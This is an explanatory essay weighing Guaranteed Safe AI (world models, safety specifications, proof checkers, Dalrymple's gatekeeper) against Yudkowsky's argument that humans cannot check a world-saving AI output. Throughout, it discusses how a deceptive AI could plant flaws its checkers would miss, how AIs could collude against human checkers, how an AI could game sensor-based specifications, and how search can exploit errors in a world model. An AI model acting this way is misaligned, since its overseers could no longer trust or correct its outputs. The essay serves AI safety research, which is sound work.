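# Guaranteed Safe AI as an answer to the claim that no world-saving AI output can be checked

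## Yudkowsky's argument that humans cannot check a world-saving output

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of approaches that would give a powerful AI system a mathematical safety guarantee by proving that its outputs are acceptable before anyone acts on them. David "davidad" Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others set it out in a 2024 paper. Two years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that any output from an AI strong enough to save the world would rest on knowledge humans lack, so humans could not check it before using it.

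Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. His argument appears in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a numbered list of about forty reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of thinking, will kill everyone. The list's common theme is that nobody knows how to align such a system, meaning make it reliably do what its builders want. Lawfare described his pessimism as stable when he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, later made the case in a book for general readers.

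### Why the output would have to be so powerful

The claim about checking matters only if the world needs an AI to do something very powerful, which Yudkowsky argues in items 5 to 7. If a careful group builds an AI too weak to be dangerous, other groups will later be able to build stronger ones, and one of them will. A sponge is also "very passively safe", he writes, but building one does not stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. So the careful group has to use its AI for a *pivotal act*, a large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the processors on which companies train AI. He offers this, without advocating it, as a mild overestimate of the power required, and he chose it partly because he can disown it.

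The *Pivotal act* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, defines the term more broadly, as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. One candidate it lists is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. That would leave the alignment problem unsolved, but the researchers would have centuries to work on it while their rivals had months. Curing cancer does not qualify, and neither does raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%.

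Yudkowsky says in item 7 that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal. People cannot stop every dangerous AI project with what they know now, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. They therefore need a system that can do things they could not have worked out themselves, which makes its output hard to check.

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the team commented on every item in Yudkowsky's list, and the need for a pivotal act was among the points they disputed most. They accepted that someone has to end the period of acute risk, but not that a few people must do it in a single unilateral act. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, calls the idea misguided in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects aligned AI systems to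 lower the risk through many contributions, such as better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of danger. He adds that a lab powerful enough to impose a ban on everyone could impose anything else as well, and that governments would see this and respond. If he is right, the outputs worth checking are smaller and more ordinary, and Yudkowsky's claim about checking matters less even if it is true.

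### The argument in steps

Items 28 to 30 make up one argument. Call a plan, design or program from an AI a *pivotal output* if carrying it out would accomplish a pivotal act. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. An AI that can produce a pivotal output is smarter than humans in the domain where it works, and it searches options that they do not (item 28).
2. Its output has its real consequences only after passing through the world, a huge domain that humans know in part (item 29).
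3. A pivotal act that humans cannot already perform depends on some fact they lack. At the least, they did not know that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want (item 30).
4. People who lack a fact on which a plan depends cannot use their own knowledge to work out all the plan's results.
5. To check a plan well enough to run it safely, people must work out all its results beforehand.
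6. So there is no pivotal output that humans can check and then, on the strength of the check, safely use.

Premise 4 is too broad as stated, because people can sometimes check an answer they did not know beforehand. For example, a user who asks a computer for the prime factors of a very large number may have had no hope of finding them, but can confirm the answer by multiplying the factors together.

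Yudkowsky could reply with his example of the air conditioner (item 36). If people in the thirteenth century were given a correct design for one, they still wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on regularities of physics that they have never met and that are not in the design. He thinks human brains are a similar domain for people today, and he cites optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis as signs of how little anyone understands them. By contrast, humans know everything there is to know about logical tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence might have no advantage there. Factoring is like tic-tac-toe in this respect, while a plan that involves new nanotechnology or persuading governments is like the air conditioner.

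People in the thirteenth century could build the machine, feel the cold air, and know that it works without knowing why. But they would learn nothing from the cold air about the ozone layer, which twentieth-century refrigerants damaged for decades before chemists noticed.

Item 31 adds that an AI that understands its own situation can choose its visible outputs to influence what people believe, including how clever they think it is. If the AI deliberately gives a plan a flaw that its readers would miss, that is much harder to deal with than an accidental flaw.

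### How strong a check he is asking for

Yudkowsky does not demand certainty, which formal proof might seem suited to provide. In item -2 of the MIRI list he says that he would accept a powerful AGI that carries out a pivotal task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. In item -1 he says that none of the difficulties are impossible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He thinks the difficulty is succeeding in practice on what he calls the first critical try (item 3). Engineers can learn from the failures of weak systems, but they have to be right the first time they run a system at a level where misalignment kills everyone.

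A check meets Yudkowsky's standard if less than half of the plans it passes would kill a billion people. Let *p* be the share of an AI's proposed plans that are this deadly, *f* the probability that the check passes a deadly plan, and *t* the probability that it passes an acceptable one. The deadly share of the plans that pass is *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*t*), which is below one half when *t*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). If 99 proposals in 100 are deadly, the check must be more than 99 times as likely to pass an acceptable plan as a deadly one. This is a modest requirement, and a check can meet it even while rejecting nine acceptable plans in ten, provided it passes fewer than one deadly plan in a thousand.

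The difficulty is with *f*, because the AI chooses which plans to submit. Suppose that a deadly plan picked at random has one chance in a thousand of passing, independently of the others, and that the AI can predict the verdict. If it looks through a thousand deadly plans, the chance that at least one would pass is about 63%. If it looks through ten thousand, the chance is above 99.9%. A check that does well on average therefore gives little protection against an AI that searches for plans that will pass. People need a check that no deadly plan within the AI's reach can pass. On Yudkowsky's terms, though, they need only be 60% confident that they have one.

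### What "checkable" could mean

Premise 5 equates checking a plan with foreseeing all its results, but people use "checkable" in at least three senses.

- **Full understanding:** a person can trace every effect of the output.
- **Judgement without understanding:** a person can tell that the output is good without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained its action.
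- **A trusted procedure:** a person relies on some method to judge the output, and what the person understands is why the method is reliable.

Item 30 is mainly an argument against full understanding, which Yudkowsky describes as figuring out "all the results" of an action sequence. He says that an AI whose plans people understood that completely would be much weaker than humans in the domain. He adds that nobody could guarantee such an understanding even of the plans of an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them. This seems right, but full understanding is an unusual standard that nobody applies to surgeons or airlines. If the argument is to rule out checking in general, it has to rest on items 29, 31 and 36.

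Those items seriously weaken the case for judging an output without understanding it. Yudkowsky says in item 29 that humans cannot inspect an AGI's output and determine whether the consequences will be good. Doctors judged aspirin by watching patients, not by inspecting the formula. A pivotal act allows no such record, because the first full run is the critical try. Small trials remain possible, but an AI that can tell a trial from the real thing can behave well in the trial (item 31). In the DeepMind alignment team opinions, one researcher mostly accepted item 29 but suggested evaluating the AI's reasoning instead of the consequences. That might help if the reasoning shown is the reasoning that produced the plan. Another hoped that interpretability tools, which read a model's internal workings, would free people from relying on behaviour alone. Without something like this, a human is poorly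 placed to judge a plan from a deceptive and much smarter AI.

A trusted procedure is harder to deceive than a human checker. A short program that tests each line of a proof against fixed rules gives the same result regardless of who wrote the proof or why. A second powerful AI used as the checker would not offer this protection, since Yudkowsky expects in item 35 that it could strike a bargain with the designer. Items 29 and 36 still apply to the proof-checking program, but for a different reason. A proof about what a plan will do in the world relies on a description of the world. If that description omits the regularity that the plan exploits, the program can pass a deadly plan even though the proof contains no error. Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, has this weakness.

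So item 30 does not establish its conclusion for every sense of "checkable". The DeepMind comments are consistent with this. The eight researchers broadly agreed that a powerful AI searches options humans cannot foresee and that human weaknesses make containment difficult, but they split over whether a humanly checkable output could save the world. The sample is small, and respondents often accepted a statement while rejecting what Yudkowsky concluded from it. Still, the disagreement seems to be over whether "we cannot check this" follows from "we could not have thought of this".

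### Christiano's reply

Christiano disputes that step. His example is an AI that proposes contributions to alignment research, and he calls the claim that humans could not verify them "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He bases this on practical experience in research and development, where, he writes, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He adds little to this, and says his list of disagreements is mostly stated without argument. But the pattern is familiar. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important result that only a very good one could have found, and testing a new processor takes far less skill than designing it. One of the DeepMind researchers rejected item 30 for the same reason.

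Against premise 4 the reply succeeds. That humans could not have produced a plan is weak evidence that they cannot check it.

Even if humans can check a plan more easily than they can produce it, it does not follow that they can check it well enough. If producing a plan is a million times beyond human ability and checking it is a thousand times easier, checking is still out of reach. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, seems to have noticed this gap. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano's intuition is that verification is generally easy in some absolute sense, not just easier than generation. The reply to Yudkowsky works only if this stronger claim is true, and experience with human-sized problems does not settle whether it is.

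Experience in research and development also comes mostly from people who want their product to work and can test it. Errors can survive even then. Alfred Kempe was not trying to deceive anyone, yet his proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. Yudkowsky grants that checking is easier in many fields but denies that alignment is one of them. A laboratory can use crystallography to test an AI's claim about how a protein folds. But if an AI claims that a method will keep a superintelligence aligned, every early prediction can come true while the system is weak, and the method can still fail once the system is strong. This is probably the best answer to Christiano, and it is awkward for him because he chose alignment research as his example.

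Christiano can reply that deceivers have a hard job too, because it is usually harder to build something that fails but survives careful examination than to build something that works. A critic who finds the flaw only has to point it out. He also accepts that there will be a first critical try, but thinks earlier experiments can still be useful. For instance, researchers could test the checkers even where they cannot test the plan, by having AI systems hide flaws on purpose and counting how many the checkers miss. The count would apply only to deceivers about as capable as those in the test, but it would still be some evidence of how well the checkers work.

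Checking is dependably easy in two kinds of case: when people can run the output and see what happens, and when the problem has an exact test of success, as factoring does. People mostly cannot test a pivotal act by running it, so checking one depends largely on having an exact test. An early response to Yudkowsky, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022), relies on exact tests by proposing to confine an AI and release only provably correct answers to formally specified questions. According to the post, the main obstacle is that nobody has a mathematical definition of the questions that people want answered.

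## How Guaranteed Safe AI would check an output by proof

Guaranteed Safe AI aims to supply such definitions for outputs that affect the physical world. People write a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world (the world model) and use it to specify which effects they will accept (the safety specification). The AI's output comes with a proof that its effects will be acceptable, and a small program checks the proof. People have to understand the model, the specification and the checking program, but not the output. Guaranteed Safe AI's advocates can therefore accept most of items 28 to 30.

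### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple first described the plan in December 2022, writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Much like Yudkowsky, he wanted an AI system that would help end the period in which someone might build an AI that destroys the world. The architecture divides jobs that a single AI often does together among separate AI services. Some learn how the world works, some help people express what they want, and others plan. People review the models, the stated wishes and the final plan.

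The plan depends mainly on three hypotheses. The *Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that people can build a world model accurate enough for this purpose, and that a group of people can understand it as well as people understand existing science, even if no one person understands all of it.

The *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis* is that people can find a set of warning signs, written in the model's terms, such that humanity is very probably safe if all of them stay near zero, and that it is technically possible to keep them there. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, gives his comparison with noise. A person who knows nothing about music can still be confident that a concert will not damage their hearing if the sound stays below 80 decibels.

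The *Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis* is that AI systems will be able to find the necessary proofs soon enough to matter. The AI's help may affect how long the check takes, but not whether its result is correct. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. They add that such methods still worked only in simple environments for AI agents that learn by trial and error.

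Dalrymple expects that if any of these hypotheses is false, people will find out before they deploy anything, so that the result is "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for the third hypothesis, because nothing is deployed without a proof, but less convincing for the other two. If the world model leaves out a dangerous process, or the warning signs leave out a kind of catastrophe, the AI can still find a proof, probably more easily.

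### Checking the principles instead of the plan

In August 2023 Dalrymple applied the plan to thirteen problems in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. The sixth is that "pivotal processes", roughly Yudkowsky's pivotal acts, probably require incomprehensibly complex plans. This problem is very close to item 30, but it is the only one of the thirteen for which Dalrymple gives no reference.

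He answers that people should check the specification and the ontology (the kinds of things in the world model and how they relate), and leave checking the plan to formal methods. He thinks this is feasible because "scientific principles and requirements are vastly simpler than engineering blueprints". The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but nobody can write down in readable form how a strong program chooses its moves.

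It is less clear that the principles are simple when a plan affects whole societies. Kolly and Segerie think a sufficient world model might need a large portion of all human knowledge. Dalrymple is hopeful that many people could share the reading. He points to Google's codebase, where at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines. That shows an organisation can review something enormous, but bugs survive code review, and Google can fix them after release.

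The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* sorts current research by Dalrymple's thirteen problems. It lists 26 research agendas that address a superintelligence fooling its human supervisors and none that address incomprehensibly complex plans. The second figure looks like an undercount, since Dalrymple offers his own programme as an answer to that problem, but it suggests that few researchers treat item 30 as a problem in its own right.

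### The three components

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, widened the plan into a family of approaches. On their definition, a Guaranteed Safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that satisfies three conditions:

1. The specification expresses the levels of risk that society accepts, which people should ideally choose together.
2. The verifier guarantees that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.
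3. The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much.

In the formal version, the world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification takes the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and the world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

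Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models are graded from 0 to 5. A level 1 model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can interpret. At level 3, human experts fully audit a model of causes and effects, which an AI may have helped to write. At level 4, someone has also proved that the model is a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. The reply to Yudkowsky needs at least level 3, because it depends on people having audited the model.

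Specifications run from level 0 to level 7. At level 3, people write rules by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise, such as a robot not colliding with anything. Level 4 takes a shortcut by having a neural network decide what counts as an instance of some human concept. If that concept is harm, people can no longer audit the part of the specification that matters most. At level 5, an AI drafts a larger specification in parts, and people audit every part. Level 7 would capture everything humans want in every context, but nobody proposes waiting for a specification that complete.

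Verifiers are ranked from level 0 to level 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above. Even very thorough testing falls below that. A level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct, relative to the world model. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this unnecessary for formal proofs, because people can instead read the program that checks the proof, which may be only a few hundred lines long.

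This works because of *proof certificates*, which are evidence that a simple program can check, even if finding it took a very powerful AI. Suppose an AI controls a water-treatment plant and has to keep the chance of ever poisoning anyone below 1 in 10,000. It could assign a non-negative risk score to every possible state of the plant. The score starts below 0.0001, is at least 1 in any state where someone is poisoned, and on average never rises from one moment to the next. Any score with these properties guarantees that the chance of poisoning is below the limit. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with a hundredth of a penny, plays only fair or losing games and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever holding a pound.

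Finding such a score for a complicated plant may be extremely hard. But the AI has to supply a proof that the score has the three properties, and the checker only has to test that proof.

### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, combined these components into a workflow that he calls a *gatekeeper*. The document is his thesis for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). For the water plant, the workflow would go roughly like this:

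1. Engineers, residents and regulators discuss the risks with an AI assistant, which turns their decisions into proposed changes to the specification.
2. Other AI assistants propose changes to the world model, using scientific papers, measurements and conversations with experts.
3. People review every change before accepting it, much as programmers review each other's code.
4. A training process adapts a powerful AI model into a controller that is easier to prove things about.
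5. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
6. A proof checker, which people have formally verified, tests the certificate. If it is valid, they can deploy the controller. If the search turns up cases where the controller fails, the training process can use them as extra data.
7. While the plant runs, monitors compare sensor readings with the world model. A backup controller can take over if the system fails to verify the main controller's next action in time.

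Dalrymple would keep the assistants that help write the model and the specification at roughly human level, while the controller and the AI that searches for proofs may be strongly superhuman. This division is sensible because the checker rejects the proof if the proof-searching AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, but no proof checker can detect that people have accepted a bad model.

Dalrymple (2024), in a later revision of *Safeguarded AI*, relaxed the standards somewhat. He aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4, and at level 2 people only test whether an AI-generated collection of models gives enough weight to particular human-made models. Because he was unsure that AI systems could find full proofs, he also allowed verifiers at level 7, whose estimates are certain to be right only if the computation runs forever. That may be good enough for a water plant, but it is much weaker than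 a proof against an AI that is looking for plans that will pass, because any finite run may miss the one case that matters. ARIA has since changed the programme's direction, although its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still includes formal models, specifications and proof certificates.

### A sample specification

Dalrymple gives an example of what a specification could look like. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

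P( ∃v : Harmed(v, AI acts) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, AI does nothing) ) < 10⁻⁴

Here ∃v means "there is some person v", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The probability that someone is harmed who would not have been harmed had the AI done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000. This compares two imagined runs of the world model with the same weather, equipment failures and so on, one in which the AI acts and one in which it does nothing. A resident's illness counts against the AI only if it occurs in the first run but not the second.

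Under the formula, an AI that saves a hundred people and poisons one other person fails, because benefits cannot offset harms. An AI could also pass by doing nothing, so people must specify the task separately. The formula does not distinguish between one victim and a million, so a powerful AI would presumably need a far lower limit for large disasters.

The formula limits a probability inside the model, while Yudkowsky is talking about the real world when he says he would accept a one-in-two chance of catastrophe. So although the limit is numerically 5,000 times as strict, the two are not directly comparable.

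### When nobody knows the odds

Suppose the engineers have two models of how the plant's chemicals react with a rare contaminant. Under the first, the controller's probability of causing harm is 2×10⁻⁵. Under the second, it is 3×10⁻⁴. The engineers think the first model is probably right, so they give it a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. The average is

0.9 × (2×10⁻⁵) + 0.1 × (3×10⁻⁴) = 4.8×10⁻⁵,

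which is below 10⁻⁴, so the controller passes.

This is the Bayesian approach, which puts a probability on each model. But the engineers may have no good reason for choosing 0.9. If they had chosen 0.7, the average would have been 1.04×10⁻⁴ and the controller would have failed. Uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to is called *Knightian uncertainty*, and Guaranteed Safe AI handles it by requiring the specification to hold under every model in a set. The controller then fails because 3×10⁻⁴ is above the limit, however unlikely anyone thinks the second model is.

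The stricter rule, which requires the limit to hold under every model, is especially useful against an AI that searches for plans that will pass. With averaging, a plan that is certain to kill people under a model with a weight of 1 in 20,000 can still pass if it is safe enough under the others. A hostile AI would look for such a plan. Under the stricter rule, one model that captures the danger is enough to block it.

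A commenter on Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture post pointed out that the method depends heavily on which models are in the set. The set must be wide enough that at least one model exposes each harmful plan, but narrow enough that some useful plans still pass. If the engineers add a third model in which any amount of chlorine is deadly, they will have to reject every controller that uses chlorine. The commenter thought that if the idea works, someone should be able to demonstrate it in a toy example, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and planned to try.

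### Can anyone specify harm?

The formula above uses the word "harmed" without defining it. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that the word is vague and that people disagree about whether it applies in borderline cases. They suggest starting with a definition that says an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome.

This mostly moves the disagreement to what the default should be. Suppose a town has had exceptionally clean water for years and the controller lets the quality fall to the legal minimum. The controller has harmed the residents if the default is the water they are used to, but not if it is what the law requires. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition just a starting point, and say that applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

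People could instead use a proxy that is easier to measure. For example, the engineers could define safe water as a chlorine reading within a certain range at twenty sensors. This would work well in normal operation, but a controller looking for the easiest way to comply might add chlorine just upstream of the sensors and leave the rest of the network untreated. The proof that it meets the specification would still be valid. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications may therefore have to be very accurate for AI systems that are good at planning. They reduce this problem a little by requiring specifications that an AI can fully satisfy, so that it gains nothing by going further, though it can still look for an easy way to satisfy them.

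Dalrymple's main reply is that nobody needs a general definition of harm. In his 2023 list, he proposes specifying only the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. This would give people time to work on the harder problem of specifying what they value. The rules can forbid many harmless things, as long as they also forbid the catastrophic ones. In the Open Agency Architecture post, he compares them to laws, which have done much to reduce bad things even though they are far from a complete account of what is good.

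Borderline cases matter much less if the aim is only to prevent extinction, because people who disagree about whether mediocre water is harmful will agree that killing everyone is harmful.

However, some catastrophes are hard to describe in physical terms. A commenter on the list gave the example of AI-powered persuasion that leaves all humans effectively insane. Everyone would still be alive and uninjured. To tell such persuasion apart from ordinary argument, the specification would seem to need an account of which arguments ought to convince people, and nobody has one.

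Dalrymple replied that the superintelligence would only submit proofs that its plans meet the specification, and would never argue with people about values. People would already have written the specification with the help of AI assistants no smarter than themselves. The world model would treat human behaviour as subject to Knightian uncertainty, and the specification would penalise plans that move the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. He expects this to make leaving people alone the best strategy. The commenter answered that any useful plan changes the future in countless ways, and that it was unclear how the rule would allow those changes while excluding propaganda. This seems a fair objection, particularly for a pivotal act, which is supposed to change the course of the world.

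### Why the designer cannot bargain with the checker

In item 35 of the MIRI list, Yudkowsky objects to using one powerful AI to check another. Suppose an AI with the secret goal of making staples designs some nanotechnology, and an AI with the secret goal of making paperclips checks the design. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can confirm from the designer's code that the commitment is real, both AIs do better by betraying the humans. In a simpler version, the design contains code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs, hidden so that the checker can see it but the humans can't.

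This worry doesn't apply to a proof checker, because it has no goals and so no promise can change its result. The AI that searches for proofs could still make a deal with the AI that designs the plan, but the deal would achieve very little. They cannot produce a valid proof of something false, however well they cooperate. If they withhold a proof, people lose a plan they might have used.

The computer that runs the checker could itself come under attack. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. In his list, Dalrymple would formally verify the whole computing environment before anyone trains a dangerous model in it. He would also limit the complexity of the plans that leave it, so that they can't contain the code of another superintelligence. This limit seems to conflict with his sixth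 problem, that pivotal plans are probably too complex to understand. Both can be true if some plans are too complex for people to follow but still much smaller than a superintelligence, as a neural network with a million neurons might be.

Collusion is more dangerous where AI systems help to write the world model. If an assistant agreed to leave out a chemical reaction that a harmful plan exploits, the checker would pass the plan. Limiting the assistants to human-level intelligence helps, since by Yudkowsky's own account human-level intelligences could not verify the commitment on which the bargain depends. But Dalrymple would make the gatekeeper's AI parts by adapting copies of a frontier model, so the assistants and the designer might share a goal or a blind spot without any bargain. Human reviewers can examine what an assistant proposes to add to the model, but they will find it much harder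 to notice something that every assistant has left out.

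## Whether a world model can be accurate enough

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI have focused on the risk that a plan proved safe in the world model will be unsafe when people carry it out in the real world.

### What formal methods prove today

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) starts with the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Before the landing, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that the design of the rover's landing computer was free of bugs. This gave no assurance that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer had no defective transistors. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect code would still leave about four-fifths of that risk.

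Biology is harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues include among possible applications an AI that verifies whether a DNA sequence has an acceptably low risk of harmful use. Dickson thinks that a precise answer would require simulating a virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need a starting state, and a map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

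A commenter under Dickson's essay raised a problem that may be deeper, since it arises even in software. Programmers can prove that their program resists certain attacks, but it is much harder to prove that it will never harm anyone else's program, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an undiscovered bug in a database server on the internet. Ruling that out would require a world model that contains the code of every system the program might reach, including the bugs.

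### True but vague

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She mainly argues that a model can be inexact as long as it contains no false statements. A model that specifies only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is a poor forecast, but it is enough to prove that a pipe rated for 60 degrees will not overheat. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and usually for some things that can't.

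This answers several objections. People don't need a complete starting state if a range is enough. They also don't need to promise a failure rate of zero, because a proof can put an upper limit on the probability of failure, as Agustín Martínez Suñé also told Dickson. Dickson had asked how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

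She applies the same idea to the virus. Scientists could show that it cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and confirming that no pairing lets the virus in. She accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

That is far more practical than simulating a body, but it covers only one route to harm. A DNA sequence could also code for a toxin, or for a virus that attacks wheat. The model is sound only if it covers every route that matters to the specification, and people cannot check routes they have not thought of. Kolly and Segerie concede that requiring safety under many models does not solve the problem of these unknown unknowns.

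Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, avoids the biology. In a comment on Ammann's post, he proposes that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, so that the synthesis machine only has to refuse everything else. Engineers could probably verify such a machine. But the board would still have to judge any new sequence, and people would want new designs from a powerful AI.

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that produced the 2024 paper, but in a reply to Ammann he called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible, and asked for a demonstration project instead of more papers. He also complained that advocates defend the approach's feasibility by discussing well-understood, closed domains, but argue for its importance by saying that current or near-future AI systems need rigorous guarantees.

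Ammann thinks the approach works best where the science is solid and chaos does not dominate, and less well where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. She also restricts it to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. With that restriction, she comes close to conceding the point of Yudkowsky's air-conditioner example, at least for an AI powerful enough to find regularities nobody has encountered.

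Omohundro would probably disagree with that reading. In his reply to Dickson, he argues that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, which would leave no undiscovered fundamental law for an AI to exploit on Earth. Even if he is right, knowing the laws is not enough for prediction. Another commenter pointed out that someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict how it freezes under pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly concede that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They would infer those facts from data and allow for uncertainty. An air conditioner needs no exotic physics, and an AI could likewise surprise people with unfamiliar facts about cells or minds.

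### Whether a dangerous AI proves that good models exist

Dalrymple and colleagues make the more ambitious argument that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it does in the most worrying scenarios, it is reasonable to assume that people can create sufficiently accurate world models.

This does not follow for models that people can audit, because the AI's knowledge may be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to an AGI.

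An attacker also needs to know less than a defender, because an AI can poison a town with one reaction that works, while people who want to prove that a plan poisons nobody must cover every reaction it might cause. Ammann gives an example of a model that worked well in practice without meeting the standard for a proof. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat. By her account, the simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most humans, yet nobody had a certified limit on its error.

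Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can make a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI is safe, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. This is a reasonable reply to someone who prefers a different method, but it does little to answer Yudkowsky, who thinks that nobody has a method that works. The inference is doubtful, because an AI that truly wanted to avoid harm could notice an unexpected reaction and stop, even if nobody had written that reaction into a model.

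### What search does to a small error

People can also include their doubts about the model in the calculation. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a plan runs for *n* steps. If the plan provably meets the specification in the model, then according to Dalrymple and colleagues people should believe that it will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

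With ε = 10⁻⁶, the chance of no model error is about 0.999 over a thousand steps but only about 0.37 over a million. A controller that acts once a second takes a million steps in less than twelve days. To keep the chance of a model error below 1 in 10,000 over that period, ε would have to be about 10⁻¹⁰. The formula overstates the risk, since many errors do no harm, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that a model that includes people has an error rate that small.

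The formula also needs ε to hold for the plan that people choose, and search can break this condition. Suppose one plan in 10⁷ exploits an error in the model. Someone who picks a plan at random will almost certainly avoid these plans, but an AI that searches 10⁹ plans will find about a hundred of them and may prefer them. If the error makes a toxic disinfectant look harmless, and the disinfectant is cheap, the AI may rank plans that use it first when it looks for the cheapest way to clean the water. In that case, the probability that the chosen plan exploits an error rises from one in 10⁷ to nearly one. This can happen without any change to the model or any hostile motive in the AI.

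The commenter who asked Dalrymple for a toy example saw this danger. Commenting on his Open Agency post, they restated the plan as a search for a theorem that a certain policy puts two strawberries on a plate, identical cell by cell though not molecule by molecule, and has no other large-scale effect. The theorem would have to hold with fairly high probability under every model in the set, and a capable but untrusted AI would search for the proof. The commenter warned that anything able to find such a policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem", but thought a statement of this kind would be worth having even if it could not withstand a superintelligent adversary.

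Ammann proposes a defence against hidden messages in an AI's output that would also partly help here. People could require the AI to prove that its solution is the only one that meets their requirements. The AI could then only supply or withhold that solution, which conveys at most one bit of information. This would stop a hostile AI from choosing the worst of many acceptable plans, but it would not help if an error in the world model determined which solution was unique. For instance, asking for the single cheapest plan could lead to the toxic disinfectant.

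### The cost of caution

A very cautious model of people can rule out every useful plan, like the model in which any amount of chlorine is deadly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them. If the set for a water plant's night operator includes tipping a drum of poison into the reservoir, no controller will pass. If the engineers leave that behaviour out, the proof no longer covers sabotage, including sabotage by an operator whom the AI has persuaded.

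Physics raises a milder version of the problem. The random motion of molecules could in principle do almost anything, so no plan would pass a check that required it to survive every physically possible event. As the strawberry comment on davidad's post notes, the models have to keep enough ordinary probability to treat such events as negligibly unlikely.

A gatekeeper will unavoidably reject some useful plans. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can predict, for every AI agent with access to a general-purpose computer, whether it will run a dangerous program. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting what the agent will do requires predicting whether the first program finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every program. A gatekeeper doesn't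 need to make this prediction for every agent, because it can reject whatever it cannot prove safe. That is why Omohundro, in his reply to Dickson, wants engineers to design systems that can be verified instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones.

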